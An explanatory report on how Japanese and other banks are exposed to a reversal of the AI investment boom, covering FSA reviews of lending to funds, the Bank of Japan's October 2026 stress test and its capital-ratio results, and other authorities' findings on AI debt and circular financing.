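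### What the loans to funds look like

A bank's risk also depends on what backs each loan. The FSA examined lending to overseas private funds by MUFG, SMFG, Mizuho and Sumitomo Mitsui Trust. This lending had grown in recent years, and borrowers in the Americas accounted for 68% of it in March 2025.

Subscription finance made up a large part. Investors in a private fund promise money in advance, and the fund calls for it when it finds something to buy. In the meantime, a bank lends to the fund and takes as collateral the fund's right to call for the investors' money. If a data centre stake bought with the loan becomes worthless, the investors still owe what they promised, so the bank loses only if they cannot or will not pay. The major banks give each investor a credit rating, set limits based on that rating, and check whether the same investors back many loans.

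This makes the banks' fund lending safer from an AI shock than its growth might suggest. A fall in AI asset prices has little direct effect on a subscription loan, although a severe enough crisis could hurt many of the investors at once. These loans are often credit lines that a fund can draw on when it needs cash. If the 9% counts only money already drawn, the banks' exposure could grow just as conditions get worse.

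Net asset value (NAV) finance is more sensitive to prices, because the bank bases the size of the loan on the value of the fund's investments. Suppose a fund has $100 million of investments and a $20 million loan, which the agreement limits to 25% of the investments' value. If the investments fall to $68 million, the loan is 29% of their value. The fund can get back to 25% by selling $4 million of investments and repaying the same amount, which leaves a $16 million loan against $64 million of investments. The bank has made the fund sell in a weak market, even though the bank itself has lost nothing.

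The banks also lend to private credit funds and take the funds' loans to companies as collateral. The bank loses money only after the fund's investors have lost all of theirs. For both this lending and NAV finance, the bank needs to know what the fund's assets are worth, but valuations of private assets usually take longer than listed share prices to reflect bad news. A loan can therefore look safely within its limit for months after the assets have lost value. Some banks look for earlier warnings in the traded prices of risky corporate loans and business development companies, or in how much the funds have drawn on their credit lines.

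### What the FSA found at the banks

The FSA was fairly satisfied with how the banks handled each type of loan, but criticized how they assessed risk across loan types. Most of the banks ran separate stress tests for each product, although some were working on tests that covered several products and began with trouble among nonbanks. Separate tests can miss how one loss leads to another. For example, a sponsor, the firm that sets up and runs a group of funds, may borrow from the same bank for several of them. If one fund collapses, investors may leave the others.

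Banks' head offices in Japan generally had records of the funds and sponsors they lent to, and knew broadly whether a fund invested in property, infrastructure, company loans or something else. But often only the banks' local offices abroad had the names and industries of the companies in a fund's portfolio. The FSA wants head offices to be able to get this information. It also warned banks against relying too heavily on a sponsor's fame and track record.

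A bank in Tokyo can count its loans to data centres and to funds, but it may not be able to say quickly how much of the fund lending depends on data centres, or on software companies that AI might displace. When the Bank of Japan calls the share of data-centre lending "not large", it is describing only the loans banks make directly. The funds add further AI exposure, and nobody appears to have a reliable total for it.

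### Is the exposure limited?

In April 2026 the Bank of Japan's governor said Japan did not have a large exposure to private credit, according to gmt8press' *Summary of speech by the Governor of the Bank of Japan* (2026). The FSA describes regional lenders' exposure to overseas funds as very small. At the major banks, much of the lending to funds depends on investors' promises rather than asset prices, and almost all overseas borrowers were in good standing at the end of 2025. The Bank still judged the financial system stable in October 2026 despite that year's withdrawals from American credit funds, but the withdrawals were a mild test because AI-linked shares had not collapsed at the same time.

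The Bank accepts that direct lending is limited, but it is concerned that Japanese banks and foreign nonbanks have become more closely connected, so trouble can spread through markets and funding as well as through loans. The nine percent figure helps in estimating what banks would lose if funds failed to repay them, but is almost no help in estimating what they would lose if the same funds sold Japanese shares and bonds.

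The Bank has the better argument here, though it has shown less than the large totals might suggest. Foreign funds hold ¥408 trillion of Japanese securities, but how much they would sell after a fall in AI shares is unknown, and some might buy Japanese shares if they thought the price had fallen too far. The Bank says only that stronger links in both directions may have made Japan more sensitive to world markets and to the behaviour of foreign funds.

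The Bank wants lenders to maintain the quality of their loans to funds and data centres, and wants those with substantial shareholdings to pay attention to share prices. It has not told lenders to stop making these loans.

The FSA, which does have power over banks, has been more specific. Its supervisors will check whether head offices in Japan assess risks across the whole group, whether banks have adequate data on sponsors and on the assets inside funds, and whether their stress tests allow for links with nonbanks. For example, the FSA suggests a stress test in which a bank assumes a fall in the value of private assets or a wave of withdrawals, works out the effect on a fund's cash and borrowing, and then follows the effects through all the bank's dealings with that fund.

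## The stress test: simulating an AI market shock

The Bank of Japan runs its own stress test of the banking system. In the October 2026 edition, it assumed that AI profits fall short of expectations and funds sell their holdings, while oil prices and interest rates rise. American shares fall to about half the level they would otherwise have reached. Internationally active banks finish the simulation with capital of 8.9% of their risk-weighted assets, instead of 12.8%. The minimum is 4.5%, or 7% with the standard buffer.

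This is good evidence that Japanese banks as a group could absorb the losses. But the largest banks must meet a higher requirement, so they have less room than those numbers indicate. A group average also cannot show whether every bank would withstand the shock or keep lending.

### From a market shock to a capital ratio

Banks long measured market risk mainly by value at risk, an estimate of the most a portfolio could lose on all but its worst days. A stress test instead estimates the losses from a rare but plausible event. Financial authorities came to rely more on such tests after the 2008 crisis, as the FSA explained in 2020. Stress tests don't estimate how likely the event is, so the Bank's results can't be used to judge the likelihood of an AI slump.

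The Bank's main tool is the Financial Macro-econometric Model, a set of equations that its staff developed in 2011 and have revised since. As Abe, Chikamatsu and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Financial Macro-econometric Model (FMM, 2022 Version)*, the model calculates results for individual banks as well as the whole sector, and it lets banks and the economy affect each other. It includes 370 banks, according to older Bank of Japan slides. The Bank runs the model itself rather than asking each lender to estimate its own losses, so every bank faces the same assumptions.

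The Bank begins by choosing how far share prices, interest rates and credit spreads will move, and estimates the effect on economic growth. It then uses interest rates and loan volumes to calculate what banks earn from lending after funding costs. A weaker economy raises credit costs, the money banks set aside or lose because borrowers cannot repay. According to Bank of Japan slides on its methods, a second model calculates how market interest rates change banks' lending and funding rates and the value of their bonds. The Bank adds the resulting profit to capital, or subtracts the loss, and divides the new capital by the new total of risk-weighted assets.

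Suppose a bank has ¥12 trillion of capital and ¥100 trillion of risk-weighted assets, a capital ratio of 12%. During the stress period it earns ¥3 trillion from its ordinary business, loses ¥2.5 trillion on bad loans and pays ¥0.5 trillion in tax and dividends, which together leave its capital unchanged. Its securities also lose ¥3 trillion in market value. The international rules generally count that loss, so capital falls to ¥9 trillion and the ratio to 9%. Under the domestic rules, the ratio stays at 12% as long as the bank does not sell the securities.

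The ratio can also fall because weighted assets grow. If the bank's borrowers become riskier and its weighted assets rise to ¥105 trillion, the same ¥9 trillion of capital gives a ratio of about 8.6%.

The model then simulates how the banks' losses affect the economy. Banks that have lost capital tend to lend less, companies that cannot borrow cut their investment, and the weaker economy leads to more bad loans. Simply multiplying today's loans by an assumed default rate would leave out this second round of losses.

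### Three scenarios

The Bank simulated three paths for the economy through March 2029, the end of fiscal 2028. The baseline scenario follows what markets expect. In the Bank's "financial adjustment" scenario, markets fall about as far as they did after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, and the economy deteriorates sharply in Japan and abroad.

The remaining scenario, "rises in foreign interest rates plus", is called the combined scenario here. A geopolitical crisis raises oil prices and then prices around the world, foreign interest rates rise, and foreign economies slow down. Meanwhile, investors come to expect less profit from AI, and nonbanks in Japan and abroad deepen the market decline by rearranging their holdings.

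Interest rates are the main difference between the combined scenario and a repeat of 2008. In most financial crises, central banks cut rates, which makes loans cheaper to repay and raises the value of the bonds that banks own. In the combined scenario, inflation prevents these cuts, so borrowers get no relief and banks lose money on both shares and bonds.

春夏冬 lists the main assumptions of the combined scenario, each as the largest gap from the baseline.

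| Variable | Largest gap from baseline | How the Bank set it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term interest rates, Japan and US | up about 1.5 percentage points | Same rise as in April 2026 |
| US share prices | down about 50% | AI-linked shares based on losses after the dot-com bubble |
| Japanese share prices | down about 40% | Same method |
| Credit spread on US BBB-rated company bonds | up about 1,100 basis points | About 600 more than in April, because of nonbank selling |
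| Fund prices | down about 35% | Calculated from the prices of the related assets |
| Real GDP | US down about 5%, Asia 7%, Japan 4% | Calculated with econometric models |

These figures are gaps from the baseline, not falls from today's level. If the baseline had American shares rising from 100 to 106, a gap of 50% would put them at 53. The difference matters more for GDP. If an economy would have grown by 4% over two years, from 100 to 104, finishing 5% below that path would leave it at 98.8. That is a recession, but a contraction of just over 1% is much milder than a 5% fall in GDP.

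### Why the dot-com collapse?

Nobody has seen an AI investment boom end, so the Bank used the collapse of internet and technology shares after 2000 as a precedent for how far AI-linked shares might fall. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American index, lost about 78% between March 2000 and October 2002.

The Bank did not apply a loss of that size to the whole market. If, for example, AI-linked companies made up 45% of the American market by value and lost 78%, that alone would take 35% off the index. For the index to fall by 50%, all the other shares would have to lose about 27% on average, which is plausible in a recession with rising interest rates. The smaller fall assumed for Japan is consistent with AI-linked companies making up a smaller share of its market.

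The dot-com years are a reasonable choice. Investors were right that the internet would change the economy, but they still lost most of their money because the profits came later than they expected and often went to other companies. Deputy Governor Uchida similarly worries that with AI, demand arrives before profits.

The assumption looks harsh in one respect, because the hyperscalers have large, profitable businesses that would limit the fall in their share prices, whereas many internet companies of 2000 had hardly any revenue. But the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, and the combined scenario includes no such help, which could make the fall worse. Private credit funds were a small part of finance in 2000, so the dot-com collapse is little use for predicting how they would behave, and the Bank had to estimate their part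 of the shock in another way.

### What changed since April 2026

In October, the Bank refined its April assumption about AI and added selling by nonbanks. The effect of this addition is clearest in the credit spread on American bonds rated BBB, the lowest grade that investors regard as fairly safe. The Bank assumed the spread would rise by about 1,100 basis points, up from about 500 in the April scenario.

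The new assumption is very severe, because the increase alone is larger than the entire BBB spread at the worst of the 2008 crisis, which was roughly 800 basis points.

A five-year bond with a face value of 100 that pays 5.5% a year is worth 100 when investors require a yield of 5.5%. If they require five percentage points more, its price falls to about 81. If they require 11 points more, it falls to about 64. In this example, nonbank selling nearly doubles the loss, from 19 to 36, not counting any rise in government bond yields.

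A fund's price depends on what it owns. A fund that held half its money in shares that fell by 50% and half in bonds that fell by 20% would lose 35%, the same loss the Bank assumed.

The rise in long-term interest rates was the same in both editions, so the change in spreads gives some idea of how much weight the Bank now places on funds. It does not isolate the effect of funds on bank capital, because the Bank's AI assumption and the banks' finances had also changed between editions.

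In April the Bank found that banks had enough capital and stable enough funding to withstand various kinds of stress, according to FXStreet's *BoJ* (2026). In October it reached much the same conclusion under a harsher assumption about credit markets. The second test makes the conclusion somewhat more reliable, but both tests used the same family of models, so any mistake in those models would affect both results.

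### The results

EconoTimes gives the capital ratios at the end of fiscal 2028, and 春夏冬 gives the minimums. The gap and the room above the minimum are differences between these figures.

| Group | Baseline | Combined scenario | Gap, in percentage points | Minimum | Room above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internationally active banks (CET1) | 12.8% | 8.9% | 3.9 | 4.5% | 4.4 |
| Domestic banks (core capital) | 10.4% | 8.8% | 1.6 | 4% | 4.8 |
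| Shinkin banks (core capital) | 14.0% | 13.2% | 0.8 | 4% | 9.2 |

Internationally active banks must also hold the capital conservation buffer of 2.5%, which raises their requirement to 7% and leaves 1.9 points of room. A bank that dips into the buffer has not failed, but international rules then limit how much of its profit it may pay out in dividends and bonuses, and the limit tightens as the buffer shrinks. Banks are meant to use the buffer in a crisis, but their managers and investors would try hard to avoid those limits.

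The shock would have to be about 1.5 times as large to bring the average internationally active bank down to 7%, and more than twice as large to bring it to 4.5%. This assumes that losses grow in proportion to the shock. They may grow faster, because when many borrowers are already weak, a further fall in income can push a large number of them into default at once.

For comparison, Global Finance's *US Banks Ace Fed's 2026 Stress Test* (2026) reported that the total capital ratio of 32 American banks fell by 1.6 percentage points in the Federal Reserve's 2026 test, which centred on a collapse in property prices. However, the Federal Reserve measures the fall from the banks' starting point rather than from a baseline.

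In the 2008-style scenario, too, all three groups finished below their baseline ratios but, taken as a whole, above the minimum. 春夏冬 does not give the ratios, but reports that credit costs on loans within Japan rise more in the combined scenario than in the 2008-style one, because higher oil prices reduce companies' profits while their interest payments stay high. A long period of expensive energy may therefore hurt a bank that lends mostly in Japan more than a fall in markets would.

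The table shows ratios for the last date in the simulation, but a bank's ratio could be lowest earlier. If share prices hit bottom in 2027 and then partly recovered, the ratio would have been lower in 2027 than in March 2029. The Bank found that ratios for the system as a whole stayed above the minimum throughout the period, but the 1.9 points of room above the buffer applies only to the final date.

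### Why internationally active banks lose most

Internationally active banks lose almost a third of their capital ratio, compared with about 15% for domestic banks and 6% for shinkin banks. Much of the extra loss comes from their business abroad. Dollars become more expensive to borrow in the combined scenario, which cuts what these banks earn on overseas loans even before any borrower defaults.

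When borrowers then default, the Bank expects overseas credit costs to rise mainly in Asia, where much of the lending is to AI-related manufacturers. GDP in the scenario also falls most in Asia, probably because the region makes much of the world's AI equipment and imports much of its oil. Losses on loans to private credit funds and data centres add to the total. A shinkin bank that lends to small local businesses has hardly any of this exposure.

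Accounting explains much of the remaining gap between the groups in the table. Generally, only internationally active banks count paper losses on securities in their capital, so the gap overstates the difference in what the groups would actually lose. A further rise of 1.5 points in long-term rates would deepen the paper losses that many regional and shinkin banks already have, but those losses would not appear in their capital ratios.

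The Bank also calculated capital on an "economic value" basis, which includes unrealised gains and losses on securities, and found that the average ratio still exceeded the regulatory level. A regional bank with a ratio of 8.8% and unrealised losses equal to 3% of its risk-weighted assets would have a ratio of 5.8% on this basis, which is thin but above the 4% regulatory level.

The same check is useful for the major banks, because not all of their bonds affect their capital either. A bank reports bonds classified as "available for sale" at market price and those classified as "held to maturity" at cost. If a bond bought for 100 falls to 90, the loss reduces regulatory capital in the first case but not in the second. In *Rising Yield Curve Pressures and Banks Resilience*, Pande and Endo (2026) examined individual banks' accounts and found a clear shift towards the held-to-maturity category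 at the major banking groups, although their total holdings of debt securities had fallen only slightly. The shift makes reported capital steadier when interest rates rise, but it doesn't reduce the fall in the bonds' value.

A bank's paper losses become real when it has to sell the assets. Silicon Valley Bank had a large stock of held-to-maturity bonds when depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day in March 2023, and it failed. Japanese banks have far more small depositors and are less exposed to such a run. But the Bank of Japan warned in October that depositors attracted by high interest rates may leave easily, and that mobile banking has made moving money easier.

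Outside evidence on interest rates is fairly reassuring. AMRO, a regional organisation that monitors East and South-East Asian economies, tested Japanese banks against a rise of one percentage point in short-term rates and three points in the longest-term rates. It measured the effect on the economic value of equity, the present value of what a bank owns minus that of what it owes. It found that the banks had become more resilient, partly because their value was less sensitive to interest rates and they had built up capital. AMRO's assumed rise in the longest-term rates was twice the Bank's assumed rise in long-term rates, but its test did not include a fall in share prices or a wave of defaults.

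### The surcharge on the largest banks

The largest banks must hold more than 7%. Every November, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, publishes a list of banks whose failure could damage the world's financial system. It sorts them into buckets, and the capital surcharge is 1% in bucket 1, 1.5% in bucket 2 and 2% in bucket 3 (S&P Global, 2025).

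When the Bank published its stress test, MUFG, Japan's largest banking group, was in bucket 2. On 25 November 2026 the FSB moved it down to bucket 1, where Mizuho already was, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026). SMFG, the other large group, is also in bucket 1. Under the rules in the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), a bank that moves up has more than a year to raise the extra capital, but a lower requirement normally takes effect immediately unless the national authorities delay it.

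| | Requirement (minimum, buffer and surcharge) | Room at a ratio of 8.9% |
|---|---|---|
| No surcharge | 7.0% | 1.9 points |
| Bucket 1 | 8.0% | 0.9 points |
| Bucket 2 | 8.5% | 0.4 points |

The 8.9% is a group average, and MUFG, SMFG and Mizuho may each end up above or below it. But these three are so large that any average weighted by size would mostly reflect them. A bank with the average result and a 1% surcharge would start to use its buffers if the fall in its ratio were about a quarter larger than in the simulation.

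MUFG's extra half point of room came from a lower capital requirement, and the move did not add to its capital. The FSB assigns banks to buckets using size, complexity, links with other institutions and similar measures, which are meant to capture how much harm a bank's failure would do. A bank can therefore move down a bucket without becoming less likely to fail.

Banks would stay well above the regulatory minimum, but that result is less reassuring for the banks that do most of Japan's lending to foreign funds. After a shock that lowered the capital ratio of the average bank in their group by almost four percentage points, they would be about one point above the level at which they face limits on dividends.

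### Weak banks behind a healthy average

Ten banks of equal size could have an average capital ratio of 8.9% even if nine had 9.5% and the tenth had 3.5%, well below the minimum. Trouble at the tenth bank could then spread to the others if depositors or lenders could not tell which bank was in difficulty.

Japanese lenders do differ this much in some respects. Norinchukin Bank, which invests the savings of farming and fishing cooperatives, was the most exposed to interest rates of the main Japanese banks in March 2025. A parallel rise in rates would have reduced its economic value by ¥1.53 trillion, or 29.9% of its Tier 1 capital, according to Risk.net's *日本の銀行の中で、農林中央金庫がEVEにおける金利上昇の影響を最も受けやすい立場に*. Norinchukin is an extreme case, and its business is unlike an ordinary commercial bank's, but a group average would be a very poor guide to the exposure of a lender in its position.

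The Bank can see these differences because its model produces a result for each bank. Abe and colleagues note that the Bank and the FSA also use the model in their joint stress test, so supervisors can follow up with a weak lender in private. The Bank's public findings are that capital stayed above the requirement "on the whole" and, on the economic value basis, describe only the average bank, so a few lenders could still have fallen short.

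The Bank of Japan has good reasons not to name individual banks. If it announced that a particular regional lender would run short of capital in a crisis, depositors might withdraw their money and cause one. It could publish the spread of results without names, such as the ratio below which the weakest tenth of banks fell. Readers could judge the system's resilience better from that than from the average.

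The Bank found that most of the institutions with relatively low resilience to interest rates had reduced their risk by cutting their holdings of yen bonds or moving into bonds that mature sooner. When interest rates rise by one percentage point, a bond with two years left loses roughly 2% of its value, while one with ten years left loses 8% or 9%.

### How much of the loss comes from AI?

The combined scenario includes an oil shock and higher interest rates as well as an AI disappointment, so the 3.9 points do not measure the effect of an AI slump alone. The causes of some losses are fairly clear. Weaker AI expectations account for much of the fall in share prices, for the bad loans to Asian manufacturers that depend on AI demand, and for the losses on data centres. Higher rates cause the losses on government bonds. The oil shock causes most of the damage to Japanese companies' profits,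 and selling by nonbanks widens credit spreads.

An AI slump without the other troubles would probably cost banks less, because central banks could cut rates and gains on government bonds could offset part of the losses on shares. In that respect, the Bank has tested a worse case than its warning describes.

The oil shock may also matter less than its place in the scenario suggests. In a separate exercise, the Bank simulated a doubling of crude oil prices and found that a limited proportion of small and medium-sized companies would become more likely to default, though the risk rose markedly for some whose costs depend heavily on oil. In April the Bank had examined the same danger abroad. It found that companies with weak credit ratings were the most vulnerable, including those outside the energy industry, and that the three largest banks had lent little to the Middle East.

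Combining the shocks still makes sense, because a bank that can survive each of them separately might not survive all of them at once. They could well arrive together, since war in Iran had already pushed up oil prices in 2026 while AI investment was adding to inflation. Also testing the AI shock by itself would show how much of the damage depends on the shocks coinciding. Without that test, the results support the claim that banks could withstand an AI slump combined with other shocks, but they don't show how much damage the slump alone would do.

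### Lending and dollars

A bank that meets every capital rule can still make a downturn worse by cutting its lending. For example, a bank might finish the stress period with ¥8.9 trillion of capital and ¥100 trillion of weighted assets, and its managers might want to return to a ratio of 10%. If they cannot raise new capital, they must reduce weighted assets to ¥89 trillion. If they do this by cutting ordinary company loans, which carry a weight of 100%, the bank lends ¥11 trillion less. This makes the bank safer, but its customers have to find the money elsewhere or cut their spending.

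The Bank's model allows for some of this, since it links banks' capital to their lending and lending to the economy. The Bank's slides reproduce results from the October 2017 report that show how much each domestic and shinkin bank's lending would change under stress. The fall of about 4% in Japan's GDP should therefore already reflect some tightening of credit. It is harder to judge how much, because the equations rely on past behaviour, and Japanese banks have little experience of a crisis in which inflation keeps interest rates up.

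The Bank attributes the financial system's resilience to the capital that banks have built up since 2008 and to the generally sound finances of the companies they lend to. A growing number of companies have effectively no net debt, and heavy borrowers have slowly become better able to pay their interest. Small companies are more divided. The most profitable have been doing steadily better, but the weakest are still losing money and would be the first to suffer if banks became cautious about lending.

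In June 2025 the FSA published a review of how regional banks prepare for stress, with continued lending as one of the aims. The FSA looked at whether banks recognise changing risks early and have thought about what they would do in a downturn. A bank that has decided in advance which assets to sell and how to raise capital is less likely to refuse loans when one comes.

The test is even less able to measure dollar funding risk. The Bank's slides describe it as a solvency model, which tests whether a bank's losses would exhaust its capital. The combined scenario includes a rise in the cost of foreign currency, which reduces profits, but a bank can run short of dollars while it is still profitable. Suppose a bank has $300 billion of dollar loans and funds $120 billion of them by borrowing in the markets for a few months at a time. If lenders refuse to renew a quarter of that borrowing, the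 bank must find $30 billion within weeks, and having a CET1 ratio of 12% would not provide those dollars.

The Bank can partly address this by obtaining dollars from the Federal Reserve under a standing agreement and lending them to Japanese banks, as it did on a large scale in March 2020, when dollars became hard to borrow. Its judgement in April that banks' funding was stable also offers some reassurance. But the agreement only gives banks time and doesn't improve the quality of their dollar loans.

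### No cyberattack in the scenarios

None of the three scenarios includes a cyberattack, although the Bank warned of growing cyber threats in the same report. The model would be a poor tool for simulating one. If an attack stopped a large bank from making payments for three days, its capital ratio might hardly move, but companies would be unable to pay their staff and other banks would wait for money they were owed. The harm would depend on how quickly the bank could restore its systems and whether its customers had another way to pay.

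Authorities have begun to run separate stress tests for cyber incidents, which have become more frequent and more sophisticated. Baudino (2026) describes these tests in *Cyber risk stress testing by authorities for the banking sector*, a brief from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute. If an attack during a market slump stopped a bank from trading or meeting margin calls, the bank would be unable to limit its losses while prices fell. The capital ratios in the October report are based on the assumption that every bank's systems keep working throughout.

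## What other financial authorities found about an AI reversal

Ten days before the Bank of Japan published its report, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) named a fall in AI-linked assets as one of three likely triggers of financial turmoil, along with cyberattacks and a jump in government bond yields. In November the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank (ECB), the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) also warned of a fall in AI-linked assets.

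Assessments by other financial authorities broadly support the Bank of Japan's view that borrowing has made the AI boom riskier for lenders, but that most banks could withstand a reversal. Some offered new measurements, while others mainly gave their judgement.

| Authority | Date in 2026 | What it measured, modelled or discussed |
|---|---|---|
| IMF | 13 October | 14 deals in which AI companies finance one another; a stress test of banks worldwide |
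| Federal Reserve | 13 November | Debt and other commitments of seven technology companies; AI exposure of the largest American banks; a survey of market contacts |
| FSB | 16–17 November | Members' discussion of AI debt and other risks |
| ECB | 18 November | Commitments of eight AI companies; euro-area exposure. Earlier in the year, a simulated private credit shock |
| Bank of England | 26 November | Its Financial Policy Committee's assessment of world markets and the British financial system |

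### The case that AI shares are worth their price

The IMF believes that the profits made so far by the companies at the centre of the AI industry have eased the pressure on share valuations, according to 金融界's *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026). That summary is labelled as AI-generated, but IMF staff Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) make a similar point in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, describing the earnings growth of the companies driving the boom as exceptional.

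The Federal Reserve found that forecast earnings for American companies had risen faster than share prices over the past year, which lowered the ratio of prices to forecast earnings, according to 第一财经's *美联储重磅报告* (2026). As in Japan, this counts against the idea that enthusiasm alone is driving prices.

The hyperscalers are also financially stronger than many companies in earlier investment booms. The Federal Reserve compares data centre construction with the broadband boom that began in the 1990s, when telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay cable that few customers yet needed. The hyperscalers' strong cash flows reduced their need to borrow until this year, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). More companies and households are also using AI services, so the new data centres have customers.

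Even so, American shares remained expensive by historical standards. Their price-earnings ratio was above its long-run median, and the extra return investors could expect from shares over safe bonds was near the bottom of its historical range. Suppose a company earns $4.50 a year for every $100 of its share price, while a government bond pays 5%. Buying the share makes sense only if investors expect earnings to grow, so even a pause in growth could bring the price down.

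The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) calls the earnings expectations behind current valuations "very ambitious". The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) says worries about financing or competition from cheaper AI models could undermine those expectations. Cheaper models would benefit businesses that use AI and might increase demand for it, but they could hurt a company that had borrowed expecting to charge today's prices.

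Some reported profits also come from rising valuations rather than sales. The ECB notes that Alphabet and Amazon record "other income" when their stakes in Anthropic, an AI developer, rise in value. If a company owns a tenth of a developer whose estimated value rises from $300 billion to $600 billion, it gains $30 billion on paper. If the developer's value then fell, the company would record a loss, perhaps just as its ordinary business was also weakening.

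Market concentration would make the damage from an AI disappointment harder to contain. The ECB warned of "extreme market concentration in U.S. technology and AI-related firms", as quoted in Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026). A pension fund that buys the whole American market to spread its risk therefore still has a lot of money in a few companies.

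Strong earnings at chip and cloud companies, like those at Japan's cable makers, are poor evidence that the developers and data-centre owners buying from them will make a profit.

### Debt and commitments beyond the balance sheet

By October 2026, borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing, about five times the total for all of 2023. This debt made up roughly 31% of the year's investment-grade bond issues by nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve gave the subject its own section for the first time.

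The seven technology companies that the Federal Reserve examined had roughly $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets. They had also signed leases worth more than $1 trillion that had not yet begun, and had made more than $2 trillion of other commitments. Some of these commitments are take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer must pay for a service even if it goes unused. Others are residual value guarantees, in which a company promises to cover the difference if an asset, such as a stock of chips, is later worth less than an agreed amount.

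The ECB counted more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at eight companies, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The eight are the seven companies in the Federal Reserve's count plus Anthropic. The two central banks used different methods, so the higher figure does not mean that commitments grew by $1 trillion.

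Neither total can simply be added to the companies' debt. The Federal Reserve counts future payments at their full amount, however distant they are. A 15-year lease at $2 billion a year adds $30 billion to such a total, but at an interest rate of 5% those payments are worth only about $21 billion today. A guarantee may never cost anything, but it is most likely to do so in an AI slump, when chips lose value and many companies have to pay at the same time.

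Meta, for example, kept such obligations off its balance sheet by building its $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana through a joint venture 80% owned by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. The project's bonds had an A+ credit rating but yielded 6.58%. The ECB has also found that credit spreads on hyperscalers' bonds have widened compared with those on other corporate bonds, a sign that investors may be less confident than the rating agencies.

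Under American accounting rules, a company records a lease on its balance sheet only when the asset comes into use. Leases on data centres ordered during the boom could therefore be recorded after it has ended. The ECB warns that if earnings disappoint, companies would gradually have to recognise the full debt, which would worsen their credit ratings. Lichtenberg compares this with December 2007, when Citigroup took $49 billion of assets from separate investment vehicles onto its own books.

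The comparison with Citigroup fits independent data-centre owners better than hyperscalers. Citigroup was a bank in the middle of a funding crisis, while a hyperscaler with large cash flows has years to meet its lease payments. The ECB's list of similarities with 2008 includes loans that outlast the assets they paid for.

The FSB's concern has also shifted toward debt. In November 2025 its members warned about high share valuations, especially those of AI companies. A year later they were more worried that borrowers would default or struggle to repay if AI revenues fell short, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026).

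### When suppliers finance their customers

Many of the authorities' doubts concern circular financing, in which a company invests in or lends to a customer that then buys its products. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and also owns part of the developer, although nobody outside the arrangement has yet paid for an AI service.

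Suppliers in other industries also finance their customers, as carmakers do when they lend to car buyers. A chipmaker may understand an AI developer's prospects better than a bank does, and if the developer finds enough paying users, everyone involved can profit. The danger is that the chipmaker's orders look like evidence of demand even though its own money helped create them. ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić said such financing makes "intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

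The IMF reviewed 14 circular deals made since 2023. Companies had provided or raised about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If all the equity went towards those promises, the remaining $1.1 trillion, plus interest on the debt, would eventually have to come from paying customers or new investors, because the debt must be repaid.

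This is the best measurement of circular financing among the authorities' assessments, but it covers only 14 deals and does not show that the buyers cannot pay. They may spread their purchases over many years while their own sales grow.

If a developer got into trouble, its supplier would expect less revenue, its investors would lose money on their stakes, and the debt in the deal would lose value. The IMF's Jason Wu warned of a "triple whammy" from such deals (Stan, 2026, *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*). In the earlier example, the chipmaker might lose $8 billion on its stake and $10 billion of next year's orders, and also have to pay lenders because it had guaranteed the value of the developer's chips.

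The Federal Reserve's view is more balanced. Large technology companies might absorb smaller firms' losses and so protect the rest of the financial system, according to 信報財經新聞's *聯儲局調查* (2026), but they could then lose much more than the debts on their balance sheets suggest.

Whether a large company can absorb a shock depends on how many of its customers fail. A chipmaker with tens of billions of dollars in annual profit could probably rescue one developer. If AI demand fell short of expectations across the industry, the chipmaker's sales would shrink while several developers needed help, and investors might start to question its guarantees.

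### Could banks and other lenders cope?

The IMF's adverse scenario, which closely resembles the Bank of Japan's, combines an energy shock, higher inflation and bond yields, and a fall in AI asset prices. The IMF found that the world's banks would remain resilient overall, but banks with 22% of global banking assets would end up with capital below regulatory limits, compared with 18% in its test a year earlier.

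The IMF's result sounds worse than the Bank of Japan's, but the two may be compatible. The Bank of Japan published results for groups of banks, while the IMF's figure is the share of global bank assets held by weak banks. It does not show how many of those banks are Japanese. A bank with 3% of global bank assets adds three percentage points to the figure even if it barely misses its limit. The increase from 18% could reflect weaker banks, a harsher scenario or both.

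Earlier in 2026, the ECB simulated a severe shock to private credit around the world, including a sell-off in shares and risky bonds. Direct losses for euro-area institutions were "limited", but insurers and pension funds faced larger losses as other assets fell in price, according to FT中文网's *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. This supports the Bank of Japan's argument that small direct lending to funds does not rule out large losses through markets, although the ECB's result is for a different region and mainly for investors other than banks.

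In November the ECB concluded that euro-area banks were not materially exposed to a correction in AI assets, although they could suffer through their links with nonbanks. Other euro-area investors have some direct exposure because technology companies have begun issuing bonds in euros to fund AI.

The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit vehicles and utilities involved in financing AI. Japan has no comparable total for its own banks. The American figure is hard to interpret because it combines lending to some of the world's most profitable companies with lending to much weaker ones. The Federal Reserve still considers the banking system sound.

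High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private debt vehicles hold much of the riskier AI debt. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that uncertainty about who bears the risk could make a sell-off worse. Investors who cannot tell which funds have made bad loans may withdraw from sound funds too.

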